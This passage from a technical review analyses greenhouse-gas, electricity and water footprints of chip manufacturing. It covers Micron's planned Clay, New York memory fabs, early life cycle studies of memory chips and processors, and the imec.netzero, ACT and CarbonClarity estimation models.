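Upstate New York has a lot of hydroelectric and nuclear power. Moving production there from Taiwan would cut the wafer's emissions by 60 percent if calculated with average grid emission factors, but by only 19 percent if gas-fired power stations met the extra demand. Much of the dispute over the Clay plant is about which figure is more accurate.

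### Four memory fabs at Clay

Micron plans to spend 100 billion dollars on four fabs, each with 600,000 square feet (56,000 square metres) of cleanroom. Micron's *Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act Analysis* (2025) says the fabs would increase US DRAM production twelvefold over two decades. Micron has since postponed opening the first fab from 2028 to 2030, according to Construction Dive. ConstructConnect reports that construction should finish by 2041 and full production should follow in 2045.

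The emissions figures below come from the *Draft Environmental Impact Statement for Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project*, which the U.S. Department of Commerce and Onondaga County's industrial development agency published in June 2025. The final version followed on 7 November. The design seems to have changed little between the two versions. EPA lists an air permit application from the same region, received in November, with 287.7 tons of volatile organic compounds and 92.2 tons of hazardous air pollutants a year, compared with 287.5 and 92.0 tons in the draft for the first two fabs.

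#### Electricity and water

At full build-out, the four fabs would use 15,674 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 1,790 megawatts. That is about half of what Samsung's chip division used in 2025 and roughly a tenth of New York State's current consumption. According to an article on the New York Rural Water Association's website, the projections for both electricity and water doubled in less than a year. Micron also plans to install 4 megawatts of solar panels on the site, which would generate enough electricity each year to run the fabs for a little over two hours.

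The plant would need 48 million gallons (182,000 cubic metres) of water a day, according to Jobs to Move America (2025), a group that campaigns for better jobs and environmental conditions in publicly funded projects. That is more than the city of Syracuse uses and equals 44 percent of TSMC's worldwide withdrawal. The water would come from Lake Ontario and most of it would return there, according to the draft, but evaporation limits how much can be returned. If cooling towers removed all the site's heat, they would evaporate about 64,000 cubic metres a day, or 35 percent of the intake, though cold winters should keep the actual loss lower.

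Lake Ontario is so large that water scarcity is much less of a concern than in Hsinchu or Phoenix. The project still needs a new pipeline from the lake. The county also plans to build an industrial wastewater plant for Micron and pipes to carry reclaimed water back to the fabs.

#### Direct emissions

The draft estimates the site's potential to emit, meaning the most it could release under the proposed operating limits. It doubles the figures for the first two fabs to cover all four. Actual emissions could be lower if the equipment runs less than its limits allow.

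| Source of direct emissions | Tonnes CO2e a year (100-year GWP) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Process tools | 881,699 | 42% |
| Fuel burned to treat exhaust from individual tools | 322,821 | 15% |
| Fuel burned to destroy solvent vapour | 285,704 | 14% |
| Heat-transfer fluids | 199,699 | 10% |
| Biological wastewater treatment | 165,346 | 8% |
| Boilers | 125,863 | 6% |
| Heaters that turn liquid nitrogen into gas | 73,285 | 4% |
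| Emergency generators and fire pump | 14,981 | 1% |
| Fuel for central catalytic abatement | 11,278 | 1% |
| Electrical circuit breakers | 8,547 | less than 1% |
| **Total** | **2,089,223** | **100%** |

The sum differs from the published total by one tonne because of rounding. Burning fuel produces 40 percent of the direct emissions, and most of that fuel is used to treat exhaust. Some of this treatment is for safety or air quality, so the fuel emissions cannot all be attributed to destroying greenhouse gases.

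The wastewater entry looks too high. The draft gives the same figure under 20-year and 100-year GWPs, although its GWP for methane is 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100. If the emissions are mostly methane and the figure is correct for 20 years, the 100-year value should be about 55,000 tonnes, which would lower the direct total by 5 percent. According to the draft, treating the waste with oxygen would avoid 159,000 tonnes, nearly the whole amount, but the total still includes the emissions from treatment without oxygen.

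The summary tables do not divide the process emissions by gas, but the draft's air-quality modelling allows a rough comparison of CF4 and NF3. It predicts average concentrations of 2.98 micrograms of CF4 and 0.07 micrograms of NF3 per cubic metre of air. If both gases leave through similar stacks, the site would emit about 43 times as much CF4 as NF3 by mass, and the CF4 would contribute about 18 times as much warming, based on the draft's GWPs. This is consistent with CF4 being hard to destroy and forming readily as a by-product.

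Burning gas also affects local air. The highest modelled hourly concentration of nitrogen dioxide, including pollution from other sources, is 186 micrograms per cubic metre, just below the federal limit of 188. A small error in the model or a few more operating hours could put the concentration over the limit. The other regulated pollutants in the federal comparison stay further below their limits.

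#### Purchased power and the site total

The draft attributes 2.27 million tonnes of CO2e a year to purchased electricity and describes this as a worst case in which fossil fuels generate all the power. Dividing the emissions by the consumption gives 0.145 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, less than half the rate of even an efficient gas-fired power station. The figure is therefore closer to an average for the regional grid, which includes hydroelectric and nuclear plants, than to the worst case.

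There is also a small arithmetic error. When the U.S. Department of Commerce added up the 100-year figures, it added the 503 tonnes saved by Micron's solar panels instead of subtracting them. Correcting this lowers the total by about 1,000 tonnes, which makes no practical difference. The choice of electricity factor matters far more:

| Electricity counted as | Scope 2 (million tonnes CO2e) | Site total (million tonnes CO2e) |
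|---|---|---|
| Carbon-free, through Micron's purchases | 0 | 2.4 |
| Regional average, as in the draft | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Gas-fired, at 0.37 kg per kilowatt-hour | 5.8 | 8.2 |

All three totals include 0.36 million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions, mostly from producing and transporting the fuel that Micron would burn. They exclude emissions from producing wafers, chemicals and machinery, which the draft describes as too uncertain to estimate. Giving a range would be better than leaving these emissions out, which counts them as zero.

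New York's climate law uses 20-year GWPs, which raise the draft's total only slightly, to 4.94 million tonnes, but change each source's share more. Process emissions fall by 22 percent because perfluorocarbons have lower GWPs over 20 years, while emissions from fuel supply nearly double because methane leaks count three times as much. Under state law, burning less gas therefore cuts Micron's counted emissions by more than it would under the usual 100-year values, and capturing CF4 cuts them by less.

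The 20-year total equals 2 percent of what the state may emit in 2030 and 8 percent of what it may emit in 2050. The draft also puts the 100-year total at 29.5 percent of emissions from New York's industrial sector. That comparison is misleading because the total includes Micron's purchased electricity, while the state inventory counts power stations separately from industry. Micron's direct emissions alone would equal 13 percent of the sector's 2022 emissions.

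#### Construction

Construction would emit 434,000 tonnes of CO2e over 16 years, as much as the finished plant would emit in about a month. The estimate covers emissions from machines, locomotives and workers' journeys, and from supplying their fuel. It excludes emissions from producing concrete and steel, which could be substantial for buildings of this size.

The soil at Clay is poor, so Micron would have to bring in 9 million cubic yards (6.9 million cubic metres) of fill for the foundations. It plans to deliver most of this by rail, which would replace 7,300 truck trips a month. According to the draft, the railway would save about 8,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. Its main benefit would be less traffic and noise.

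### Objections and replies

The draft drew more than 600 public comments. Sierra Club's *Micron’s NY Semiconductor Complex Must Address Pollution Impacts* (2025) summarises a 37-page letter arguing that the draft understated Scope 2 emissions and left out much of Scope 3. The low emission factor supports the first objection, at least if the draft's figure is meant as a worst case, and the omission of materials and machinery supports the second.

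Another critic, Jobs to Move America, wrote that Micron had no meaningful plan for cutting emissions or meeting its renewable energy commitment, and that electricity customers and taxpayers might have to pay for new infrastructure. According to the draft, design measures, operating limits and clean power would avoid 77 percent of potential emissions. But 96 percent of the 8.2 million tonnes attributed to project design comes from limits on how long Micron may run its boilers, nitrogen heaters and emergency generators. A plant would have little reason to run emergency generators all year, so most of this saving is relative to an unrealistic level of operation.

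#### Would renewable purchases cover the added load?

Micron has promised to buy 100 percent carbon-free electricity through long-term contracts and certificates. Sierra Club (2024) argues that New York's Green CHIPS programme, which subsidises chip plants, requires 100 percent renewable power. The standards differ because nuclear power is carbon-free but not renewable.

Either kind of purchase could bring Micron's market-based Scope 2 emissions to zero, but some purchases, such as certificates from an existing hydroelectric dam, would add no new supply. Covering the full load with new solar would take about 15,000 megawatts of capacity, if each megawatt produced as much as the draft expects from Micron's own panels. Even then, generation would match consumption only over a full year, because the fabs also run at night and through the winter.

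The agencies base their case on state policy. New York law calls for 70 percent renewable electricity by 2030 and a zero-emission power supply by 2040, a year before the last fab is due to be finished. In the draft, the agencies expect the state and the utility to plan any new generation for the later fabs in line with those targets. If New York meets the 2040 deadline, the plant's Scope 2 emissions will largely disappear with or without certificates. But Micron's demand makes the deadline harder to meet, and the first fabs would run for up to ten years before 2040. Contracts for new power plants that can deliver to upstate New York, with output matched to the fabs' demand hour by hour, would be much better evidence that Micron is covering its own load.

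#### Approval and the court challenge

The draft concluded that the plant would have a significant adverse effect on greenhouse gas emissions. Federal law requires agencies to examine such effects but not to reject a project because of them. The Commerce Department approved payment of federal subsidies on 16 December 2025, citing the national need for memory chips, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*.

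New York's climate law requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to justify approving any project that is inconsistent with the state's emission limits, and to consider alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. The department issued such a justification for Micron on 12 December 2025. *DEC clears path for Micron project in Central New York* (2025) reports that the department also granted wetland and water permits that month, while a draft air permit remained open for comment. In 2026, the department published a notice on a dam safety permit for the site (NYSDEC, 2026).

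In January 2026 Jobs to Move America and a residents' group, Neighbors for a Better Micron, asked a state court to annul the county agency's adoption of the final statement and the state's climate justification (Jobs to Move America, *Verified Petition*, 2026). If the court does so, the agencies would have to revisit their decisions, but they could approve the plant again with a fuller analysis or stricter conditions.

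## Life cycle studies of single chips since 2002

Micron's impact statement covers a whole plant but leaves out emissions from making the wafers, chemicals and machinery the plant will buy. Life cycle studies of single chips try to include at least some of these. Williams, Ayres and Heller's *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (2002) adds up the inputs to a 2-gram, 32-megabyte DRAM chip. It was the first significant journal article of its kind, according to Boyd's *Life-cycle Assessment of Semiconductors* (2009). Boyd's work, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, covers processors and two kinds of memory in much more detail.

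### The 2-gram memory chip

The study by Williams and colleagues covered making the wafer from quartz, processing it in the fab, packaging the chip, and using it for four years in a home computer. It counted the energy used to make the chemicals, but only to ordinary industrial purity, and left out buildings, machinery and transport. An unnamed firm in Western Europe supplied the list of chemicals. Most other data came from industry surveys, government statistics and technical literature.

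| Input for one chip | Mass (grams) |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuel for production | 1,200 |
| Fossil fuel for electricity in use | 440 |
| Chemicals used in the fab | 72 |
| Nitrogen and other elemental gases | 700 |
| Water used in the fab | 32,000 |

"The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip" takes its title from the combined weight of the fuel and chemicals needed to make and use one chip. Including gases and water would bring the total to 34 kilograms. The fab accounted for 48 percent of the energy, using the chip for 27 percent, and producing the bare wafer for 10 percent. Producing the copper and epoxy that make up nearly all of the chip's weight took only 0.3 percent.

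The figure for use looks too high. The paper assumes the chip draws 0.3 watts for two hours a day, which comes to 0.88 kilowatt-hours over four years, or 280 grams of fuel at the paper's conversion rate. The published 440 grams would require just over three hours of use a day.

The electricity data for the fab are more reliable, since four sources gave between 1.4 and 1.6 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre of wafer. The chemical data ranged from 1.2 to 610 grams per square centimetre, a factor of about 500. The lowest value came from a US government register that covered a substance only if a plant handled more than 11.3 tonnes of it a year. Williams and colleagues used the unnamed firm's figure of 45 grams. At least 11 of those grams are water, because the firm's list counts dilute acids and other solutions at their full weight.

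Adding up masses also understates the climate effect of the fluorinated gases. The firm's list includes five, totaling less than 0.2 grams per chip. If the shares EPA assumes for etching escaped untreated, they would cause as much warming as about one kilogram of carbon dioxide. Burning the 1,200 grams of fuel would release roughly three kilograms of carbon dioxide.

### The argument from order

Producing the chip took about 630 times its weight in fuel and chemicals. Williams and colleagues estimated that making a car takes about twice its weight in fuel. They attributed the difference to entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. A chip is an extremely ordered object made from much less ordered materials, and creating order takes energy. In their best example, making a kilogram of wafers took 2,130 kilowatt-hours, 160 times as much as making a kilogram of raw silicon, partly because less than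 a tenth of the silicon ended up in the wafers.

From this, Williams and colleagues proposed a trend they called secondary materialisation, in which making more complex products takes more energy and more materials that do not end up in the product. This would undermine the hope that economies can grow while using less material. They acknowledged that more efficient production might outweigh the effect.

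Thermodynamics supports the direction of the argument but not its size. The minimum work needed to separate a share x of impurities from one mole of material is:

W = −RT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

Here R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. For silicon with 1 percent impurities at room temperature, this comes to about 0.0014 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Actual wafer production used over a million times as much. Nearly all of the energy therefore depends on production methods, and better methods could save a lot of it without making the product less ordered.

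The comparison by weight drew criticism as soon as the study appeared. Farhang Shadman, who directed a partly industry-funded research centre on cleaner chipmaking, told Salon (2002) that weight "is not a logical basis for normalizing the environmental impact" because every high-technology product would score badly. Heller, who co-wrote the study, said that a fair judgement depends on what the chip replaces.

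Shadman was right that the ratio cannot show whether a chip is worth making, because a heavier package would improve the ratio without reducing emissions. But the ratio does show why analysts should not estimate a chip's footprint from its weight, which was a problem at the time. Boyd describes, for example, a 1997 study in which the Japanese electronics company NEC took computers apart and weighed the pieces.

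Boyd also criticised the data. The electricity figures included industry-wide averages, which cover more than fabs, and measurements from smaller wafers, which fabs process less efficiently. The calculation left out the test wafers that a fab processes alongside its products. Boyd still considered the results useful because Williams and colleagues had compared several independent sources.

### Measuring one process step at a time

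Boyd modelled processors at seven nodes, from 350 nm in 1995 to 45 nm in 2010, made in a hypothetical fab in Santa Clara, California. Most of the data came from measurements of individual machines. Instruments identified and measured the gases entering the process chamber, leaving it and leaving the abatement unit. For each element, the amounts going in and coming out had to agree to within 10 percent. Power meters recorded each machine's electricity use. Boyd took the data for lithography and some furnace steps from other researchers.

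The model adds up the steps in the order a fab would carry them out, then adds the cleanroom, cooling and other shared systems. In simplified form:

Burden per working die = (all process steps + share of shared systems) ÷ (line yield × wafer yield × dies per wafer)

The formula includes both the yield of dies on a wafer and line yield, which is the share of started wafers that leave the fab as products. Some wafers break, and others are used only for tests. Line yield rose from 58 percent at 350 nm to 88 percent at 45 nm.

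With this method, an analyst who knows the sequence of steps can estimate the burden of a new chip before production starts. The method also shows why a longer process need not mean a larger burden per die. The number of steps grew from 147 to 251, but dies became smaller and yields improved. The wafer area the fab processed for each working die, including test wafers, fell from 6.2 to 1.8 square centimetres. If every step had the same burden per square centimetre, the fab's burden per die would have halved despite the extra steps.

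Boyd had no such measurements for the supply chain. For buildings and machinery, the model multiplies their cost by the average emissions per dollar in the industries that supply them. This can overstate the emissions from producing chipmaking equipment, because its high price also covers research and profit.

The data on chemicals are a bigger problem. Boyd took production data for 30 of the 110 chemicals from textbooks and similar sources, and estimated another 27 from their price. Boyd gave the other 53 the same value, 3.1 megajoules per kilogram, which does not reflect semiconductor purity. Williams and colleagues had considered a case in which purifying each chemical took as much energy as making trichlorosilane, the raw material for polysilicon. That energy, about 535 megajoules per kilogram, is over 170 times Boyd's value and would nearly double the fuel needed to produce their memory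 chip. Boyd's finding that chemicals contributed little to a processor's footprint therefore cannot rule out a large burden from purification.

### Electricity, gases, materials and infrastructure

Running the 45 nm processor caused 92 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions. The fab's electricity, fuel and escaped gases together caused 2 percent. Silicon, chemicals, infrastructure and transport made up most of the rest, so the fab caused only about a quarter of the emissions from making the chip. The fab's share was low partly because Boyd's fab had abatement equipment and ran on Californian electricity, which emitted 0.28 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. Boyd also modelled a fab in China that had no abatement and ran on a grid emitting 0.88 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

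Abatement substantially reduced emissions for all three products. Without it, the processor fab's emissions were 8 to 17 times higher, and total life cycle emissions were 24 to 30 percent higher for flash memory and 42 to 88 percent higher for DRAM. Boyd may have understated the effect of NF3. She reports 4.8 grams of unreacted NF3 per wafer and estimates that a fab starting 10,000 wafers a week would emit nearly 17,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. Multiplying the NF3 per wafer by the annual number of wafers and the gas's global warming potential gives about 43,000 tonnes.

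For flash memory, with abatement in place, the fab's electricity was the largest source of greenhouse gases, followed closely by silicon, chemicals and infrastructure. Infrastructure was the largest source of smog-forming and acidifying emissions. A manufacturer that considered only carbon would therefore set somewhat different priorities.

Boyd's processors needed far more energy in use than in production, while Williams and colleagues found the opposite for their memory chip. The results are compatible because the memory chip drew 0.3 watts, whereas the processors drew from 14 watts at 350 nm to 146 watts at 45 nm. *Challenges and complexities in application of LCA approaches* (2014) puts the energy for use at 151 megajoules per die at 350 nm and 1,593 at 45 nm. The 45 nm figure matches Boyd's assumption of 6,000 hours at 17 percent load. It is 94 percent of the total, which leaves about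 100 megajoules for everything else.

The same paper gives 10,206 litres of water per die for the use of a 45 nm processor, or about 69 litres per kilowatt-hour. Boyd's thesis counts 1.76 litres per kilowatt-hour as consumed in power generation, which would put the processor's total at only about 260 litres. The paper's figure probably includes cooling water that power stations withdraw and mostly return.

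### How the unit changes the trend

The energy use and greenhouse gas emissions of the processors Boyd studied generally rose per wafer and per die between 1995 and 2010, but fell relative to computing speed, measured in millions of instructions per second. Emissions per wafer rose partly because the manufacturing process became longer and factories became more expensive, while the increase per die came entirely from the electricity the chips used in operation.

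Boyd's DRAM data show the reversal even without the operating phase. The table below combines Boyd's chip sizes with the minimum memory that each year's version of Windows required. Boyd gives the chips' capacities in gigabytes, but no memory die held that much at the time, so the calculation treats them as gigabits.

| Year | Node (nm) | Silicon per gigabit (mm²) | Memory Windows required (megabytes) | Silicon to run Windows (mm²) |
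|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 250 | 1,000 | 4 | 32 |
| 1999 | 180 | 688 | 16 | 88 |
| 2001 | 130 | 248 | 32 | 63 |
| 2004 | 90 | 93 | 64 | 48 |
| 2006 | 70 | 55 | 64 | 28 |
| 2008 | 57 | 37 | 512 | 152 |

The silicon needed to store each gigabit fell by 96 percent, but the silicon needed to run Windows grew almost fivefold because Windows came to require many more gigabits.

The second trend depends heavily on the last row. If the series had ended in 2006, the silicon needed for Windows would have fallen slightly. Most computers also had more memory than the minimum. The table shows that the choice of unit can reverse a trend, but it is weak evidence for how fast the burden of an actual computer's memory grew.

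Boyd argued that the functional unit should be the computing power or memory that a particular task requires at a particular time. A million transistors did much less for a computer user in 2009 than in 1995, so measuring emissions per transistor overstates progress. Boyd's unit suits a study of how the burden of personal computing has changed, although it attributes the effects of software growth to the chip. Emissions per square centimetre of wafer are more informative for judging whether a fab has become cleaner, provided the products are similar.

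The confusion between bits and bytes probably also affects Boyd's comparison with Williams and colleagues. Boyd compared the 32-megabyte chip in the Williams study with a 250 nm chip of 128 megabytes and attributed some of the differences to the Williams chip being older. If the 250 nm chip held 128 megabits, or 16 megabytes, the Williams chip was probably the newer design. The energy and material totals of the two studies still agree to within a factor of ten.

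In a study of flash memory, Boyd took up Heller's question of what a chip replaces by comparing a 96-gigabyte flash drive for a laptop with a hard disk of the same capacity. The flash drive needed 724 megajoules over its whole life, while using and transporting the hard disk took 1,120. But Boyd assumed that the hard disk ran for 25,400 hours in four years, or 17 hours a day. At six hours a day, it would have needed only about 400 megajoules. Which drive needed less energy would then depend on the flash drive's power use and on the energy for making the hard disk, which Boyd did not include.

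### Comparing studies by area

In *The Environmental Footprint of IC Production*, Pirson, Delhaye and colleagues (2022) compared 27 sources published since 2010, including company reports, industry roadmaps, scientific papers and commercial databases. They converted energy use, carbon footprint and water consumption to values per square centimetre, and used ten features to describe each source's scope. The values varied widely, mainly because the sources covered different parts of the production chain, but the environmental burden per square centimetre clearly rose as nodes shrank below 130 nm.

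The burden per square centimetre also had not fallen significantly compared with values from 1980 to 2010. Boyd cites US data showing that electricity use was about 1.5 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre in both 1995 and 2005. More efficient fans, pumps and chillers evidently did little more than offset the additional process steps. According to Pirson and colleagues, the total area of silicon produced grows by 3.6 percent a year. At that rate it doubles in about 20 years, and so would the industry's burden if the burden per square centimetre stayed the same.

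Ruberti (2024), in *Environmental performance and trends of the world's semiconductor foundry industry*, found that contract chipmakers' greenhouse gas emissions per unit of production fell by 32 percent between 2012 and 2021, but energy and water use per unit hardly changed, and waste increased. Better abatement and purchases of renewable electricity could explain why emissions fell without a matching drop in energy use.

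Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing environmental impacts of nanoscale semi-conductor manufacturing*, studied embedded non-volatile memory, which keeps data without power and shares a die with other circuits. They assessed climate change, water use, particulate matter, and the use of minerals and metals, and found an improvement from 2018 to 2020. This is consistent with Pirson and colleagues, because a fab can raise its yield and reduce waste over several years of making a product but still have a larger environmental burden per wafer when it moves to a newer node.

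### Old values and newer evidence

The values from Williams and colleagues and from Boyd describe processes too old to represent current chips. The memory chip data date mostly from the 1990s. Boyd's newest processor had nine layers of copper wiring, less than half as many as recent processors have. Neither study covers EUV lithography or HBM.

Later evidence supports the finding that the burden per wafer rises from one node to the next. imec, a Belgian research centre, found in 2020 that energy use, water use and emissions all increase with each new node. Silicon Semiconductor's *Chip manufacturing at a sustainability crossroads* reports an estimate by the analysis firm TechInsights that, other conditions being equal, manufacturing emissions near 2 nm are about three times those at 90 nm. The emissions of TSMC and the memory makers also support the finding that electricity and abatement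 play a central role.

Boyd's finding that use outweighs production does not hold for most phones, and cleaner electricity in data centres would weaken it for accelerators too. Williams and colleagues identified the energy needed to purify chemicals as their largest uncertainty, and it was still unresolved in Boyd's thesis seven years later. Resolving it would require suppliers to publish energy data for the chemical grades they sell to fabs.

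## Models of a typical fab: imec.netzero, ACT and ForgetMeNot

Repeating Boyd's step-by-step measurements for a 3 nm processor would require access to a fab that makes such processors, and chipmakers keep their recipes secret. Analysts therefore rely on models of a typical fab. imec.netzero simulates the whole process step by step, ACT multiplies a few averages, and ForgetMeNot estimates only fluorinated compounds.

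### imec's virtual fab

imec builds a wafer's footprint from the bottom up. The model starts with a process flow, the ordered list of steps for one node. Each step has a recipe, which sets the gases, chemicals and processing time, and a tool with its own power demand. The model then works out how large a fab has to be for a given output, including its cooling, water treatment and abatement. From the resulting inventory, it calculates warming, water use and other effects per wafer, and the user's die size and yield turn the wafer's footprint into a chip's.

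imec.netzero covers process gases, leaking heat-transfer fluids, fuel, electricity, purchased materials and waste, but not the production of buildings and machinery. Auditors have checked the method against the international standards for life cycle assessment, but their check cannot show that the recipes match those of a real fab. imec states that its technologies do not represent any specific manufacturer's.

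Partners in imec's programme, including TSMC, Samsung and the toolmakers ASML and Lam Research, use a private version that gives detailed results and covers future nodes. Google and Nvidia have also used the tool for their accelerators. The free public version offers fewer options and leaves out Scope 3, according to Tech Design Forum's *Imec makes virtual fab public for green analysis*.

### What the virtual fab finds

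*Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography* (Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin, 2024) gives results for a wafer at imec's N3 node, its version of 3 nm. The rows for each source below come from the paper's rounded percentages.

| kg CO2e per N3 wafer | No abatement | Full abatement | Full abatement, French electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions | 641 | 128 | 125 |
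| Electricity | 1,029 | 1,022 | 120 |
| Purchased materials and waste | 272 | 270 | 277 |
| **Total** | **1,941** | **1,420** | **522** |

The first two columns use an assumed carbon intensity of 0.509 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the industry average, and the last uses 0.052. "Full abatement" means that every relevant tool has abatement equipment, with efficiencies taken from the IPCC's method. Even with full abatement, a fifth of the direct emissions escape.

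Materials and waste account for 19 percent of total emissions when a fab uses average electricity, but 53 percent when it uses low-carbon French electricity, because cleaner power at the fab does not reduce its suppliers' emissions. The public version leaves out Scope 3, so it understates emissions by the largest share for fabs with the cleanest electricity.

For the newer N2 node, imec (2025) gives about 1,600 kilograms per wafer and attributes nearly 40 percent of it to dry etching and lithography. For 3 nm, DIGITIMES reports an imec estimate that the same two areas account for 45 percent of Scope 1 and 2 emissions. If materials and waste make up the other 19 percent of total emissions, that share is about 36 percent of the total, which is fairly close to the N2 figure.

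Comparing the two wafer totals is riskier, because part of the difference between them probably comes from changes in the model or its assumptions. Electricity accounts for at most 60 percent of the N2 footprint, or 960 kilograms, less than the 1,022 kilograms for N3. Yet imec finds that energy use per wafer rises with each generation.

imec's findings on EUV lithography have changed more clearly. ACT's electricity figures, which come from imec's 2020 work, are 41 percent higher for a 7 nm process with EUV than for one without. In 2025 imec reported that EUV significantly lowers energy use per wafer at the same node. Anyone who compares the two processes with ACT's original data could draw the opposite conclusion from someone using the current virtual fab.

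#### Testing changes to a process

A step-by-step model can show whether reducing one environmental impact increases another. imec developed an etching method that feeds gas in very short pulses. In one process, this method eliminated two of three high-GWP gases and cut CF4 use by 98 percent. But the etching took longer, so electricity and material use rose, and so did the overall environmental impact. imec then used conventional etching for the thickest layer and pulsed etching for the rest, which brought the overall impact below that of the original process.

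A new method of cleaning the back of the wafer worked better from the start. It merges two repeated steps, oxidation and etching, into one, takes less than half as long and uses half as much water. According to imec, it reduces environmental impact by 37 percent, as measured by a score that combines emissions from all three scopes with water use and material scarcity.

The effect on a whole fab is smaller. Gallagher (2025), in *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing*, estimates that if such savings were applied to 10 percent of the wet steps at 28 nm, a fab making a million wafers a year would save about 6 million kilowatt-hours and 40 million litres of water annually, or 6 kilowatt-hours and 40 litres per wafer. By ACT's figures, making a 28 nm wafer takes 640 kilowatt-hours, so the electricity saving is about 1 percent.

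imec also warns that small losses in yield can cancel such gains. It estimates that losing 2 percent of the yield of a large N2 die causes about 42 tonnes of CO2e, but does not say over how many wafers. In a fab that starts 60,000 wafers a month, the volume Gallagher and colleagues assume for N3, a 2 percent loss would waste the equivalent of 1,200 wafers, or 1,900 tonnes a month. The published figure matches less than a day's production at such a fab.

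### The ACT formula

ACT is much simpler. Gupta, Elgamal and colleagues (2022), in *ACT*, designed it for engineers who need a quick estimate before a chip exists. For a processor die, the formula is:

Embodied carbon = A × (E × G + F + M) ÷ Y

A is the area of the die and Y is the yield. E is the electricity the fab uses per square centimetre, and G is the emissions per kilowatt-hour on its grid. F and M are the emissions per square centimetre from process gases and from producing raw materials. Depending on the node and the fab, E ranges from 0.8 to 3.5 kilowatt-hours and F from 0.1 to 0.5 kilograms of CO2e. M is about 0.5 kilograms at every node.

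The paper also gives a range of 0.1 to 0.4 kilograms per square centimetre for the result before multiplying by area. This must be a mistake, because materials alone add 0.5 kilograms and dividing by the yield can only raise the total.

ACT estimates memory's footprint differently, multiplying the memory's capacity in gigabytes by a per-gigabyte carbon factor taken mostly from manufacturers' reports, so a user cannot vary the fab's grid or abatement separately.

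ACT leaves out the construction of fabs and machinery, so Gupta and colleagues call its results a lower bound. They estimate emissions of 17 kilograms for the chips in an iPhone 11 and 21 for those in an iPad, compared with 23 and 28 based on Apple's product reports. Apple does not publish a figure for the chips alone, so they assumed that chips cause 44 percent of each device's manufacturing emissions, which is Apple's average for all its products. The comparison is therefore only a rough check.

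#### An example with an 8-square-centimetre die

Take a die of 8 square centimetres, about the size of the largest accelerator dies. ACT's 5 nm value for electricity is 2.75 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre, and Taiwan's grid emits 0.474 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. For gases, imec's N3 wafer with full abatement gives 0.18 kilograms per square centimetre. With a yield of 87.5 percent, the result is:

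8 × (2.75 × 0.474 + 0.18 + 0.5) ÷ 0.875 ≈ 18.1 kg CO2e

The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

| Case | kg CO2e per working die |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 18.1 |
| Yield of 45 percent | 35.3 |
| Upstate New York's average grid (0.145 kg per kilowatt-hour) | 9.9 |
| French electricity (0.052 kg per kilowatt-hour) | 7.5 |
| No abatement (0.91 kg of gas emissions per cm²) | 24.8 |
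| French electricity and no abatement | 14.2 |

A yield of 45 percent corresponds to one defect per ten square centimetres and no salvaged dies. Removing abatement raises the footprint by 37 percent on Taiwan's grid and by 89 percent on France's.

The formula also leaves out the wasted silicon at the wafer's edge. If complete dies cover 73 percent of the wafer, as with Nvidia's H100, the starting estimate rises from 18.1 to 24.8 kilograms. For a large die, counting this waste raises the estimate as much as assuming no abatement does.

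With the industry-average grid, ACT's formula gives about 1,470 kilograms for a whole wafer before yield losses, close to the 1,420 that imec's virtual fab gives for N3. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent models would be, because ACT's electricity data come from imec, as do the gas emissions used in this example.

#### How others use ACT

ACT is now used for more than early design studies. Meta uses it in its sustainability reporting, according to Cornell Tech's *ACT ISCA*. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede, 2025) uses it to estimate the footprint of servers, but replaces some values that the original ACT paper gave without a reference.

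Lee, Lewis and colleagues (2026) present Meta's new version of ACT in *Architecture Carbon Tool v3*. This version keeps the original formula as an option, with a choice of 95, 97 or 99 percent abatement, and adds data from imec.netzero. They say the tool is for rough comparisons and unsuitable for formal audits.

In one of their examples, moving the production of a Dell server's processors, memory and storage from Taiwan to the United States cuts the estimate by 39 percent, from 1,518 to 926 kilograms, because the tool multiplies each component's entire footprint by the ratio of the two countries' grid intensities. But moving a fab does not change how much gas escapes from its equipment. In the earlier die example, electricity causes 66 percent of the emissions, so a grid that was 39 percent cleaner would reduce the die's footprint by only 26 percent.

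### Ranges instead of single values

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CarbonClarity*, replace ACT's fixed values for electricity, grid, gases and yield with probability distributions.

For electricity, they start with imec's values and apply TSMC's reported efficiency gains for each year after a node enters mass production. At 28 nm, efficiency improved by a factor of 2.6 in three years. They place a bell curve around each year's value and average the curves. For the grid, they weight several years of data by where fabs make the node. At 10 nm, for example, Taiwan had 69 percent of capacity and South Korea 31 percent. Yields come from TSMC's defect densities and the Poisson model. Combining the four distributions gives a range for each node:

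| Node | Mean (kg CO2e per cm²) | 95th percentile (kg CO2e per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 1.18 | 1.92 |
| 7 nm | 2.52 | 4.13 |

The true figure should stay below the 95th percentile in 95 percent of cases. For 8 square centimetres at 7 nm, the mean would be 20 kilograms and the 95th percentile 33.

Large dies have an even wider range because their yield is so sensitive to defects. Chen and colleagues compare AMD's 32-core EPYC server processor, which has four smaller dies, with a hypothetical version on a single die of 7.77 square centimetres. The 95th percentile is 29 kilograms for the four dies and 51 kilograms for the single die, even though the four have a larger total area.

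Electricity per square centimetre contributes the most uncertainty. Much of that uncertainty reflects changes over time, so a buyer who knows when the fab made a chip could narrow the range. The distributions may also be too narrow because they rely heavily on imec's data, and an error in that data would shift the whole range. Chen and colleagues note differences of up to 45 percent between imec's 2020 and 2023 results.

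Gas emissions contribute the least uncertainty, but this finding depends on assuming 95 percent abatement and a fossil-heavy grid. The normal distribution that Chen and colleagues use for gas emissions is also doubtful. They cite an IPCC error of 300 percent for SF6. If this is the usual 95 percent range, about a quarter of the distribution lies below zero, but a fab cannot emit a negative amount of SF6.

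### ForgetMeNot

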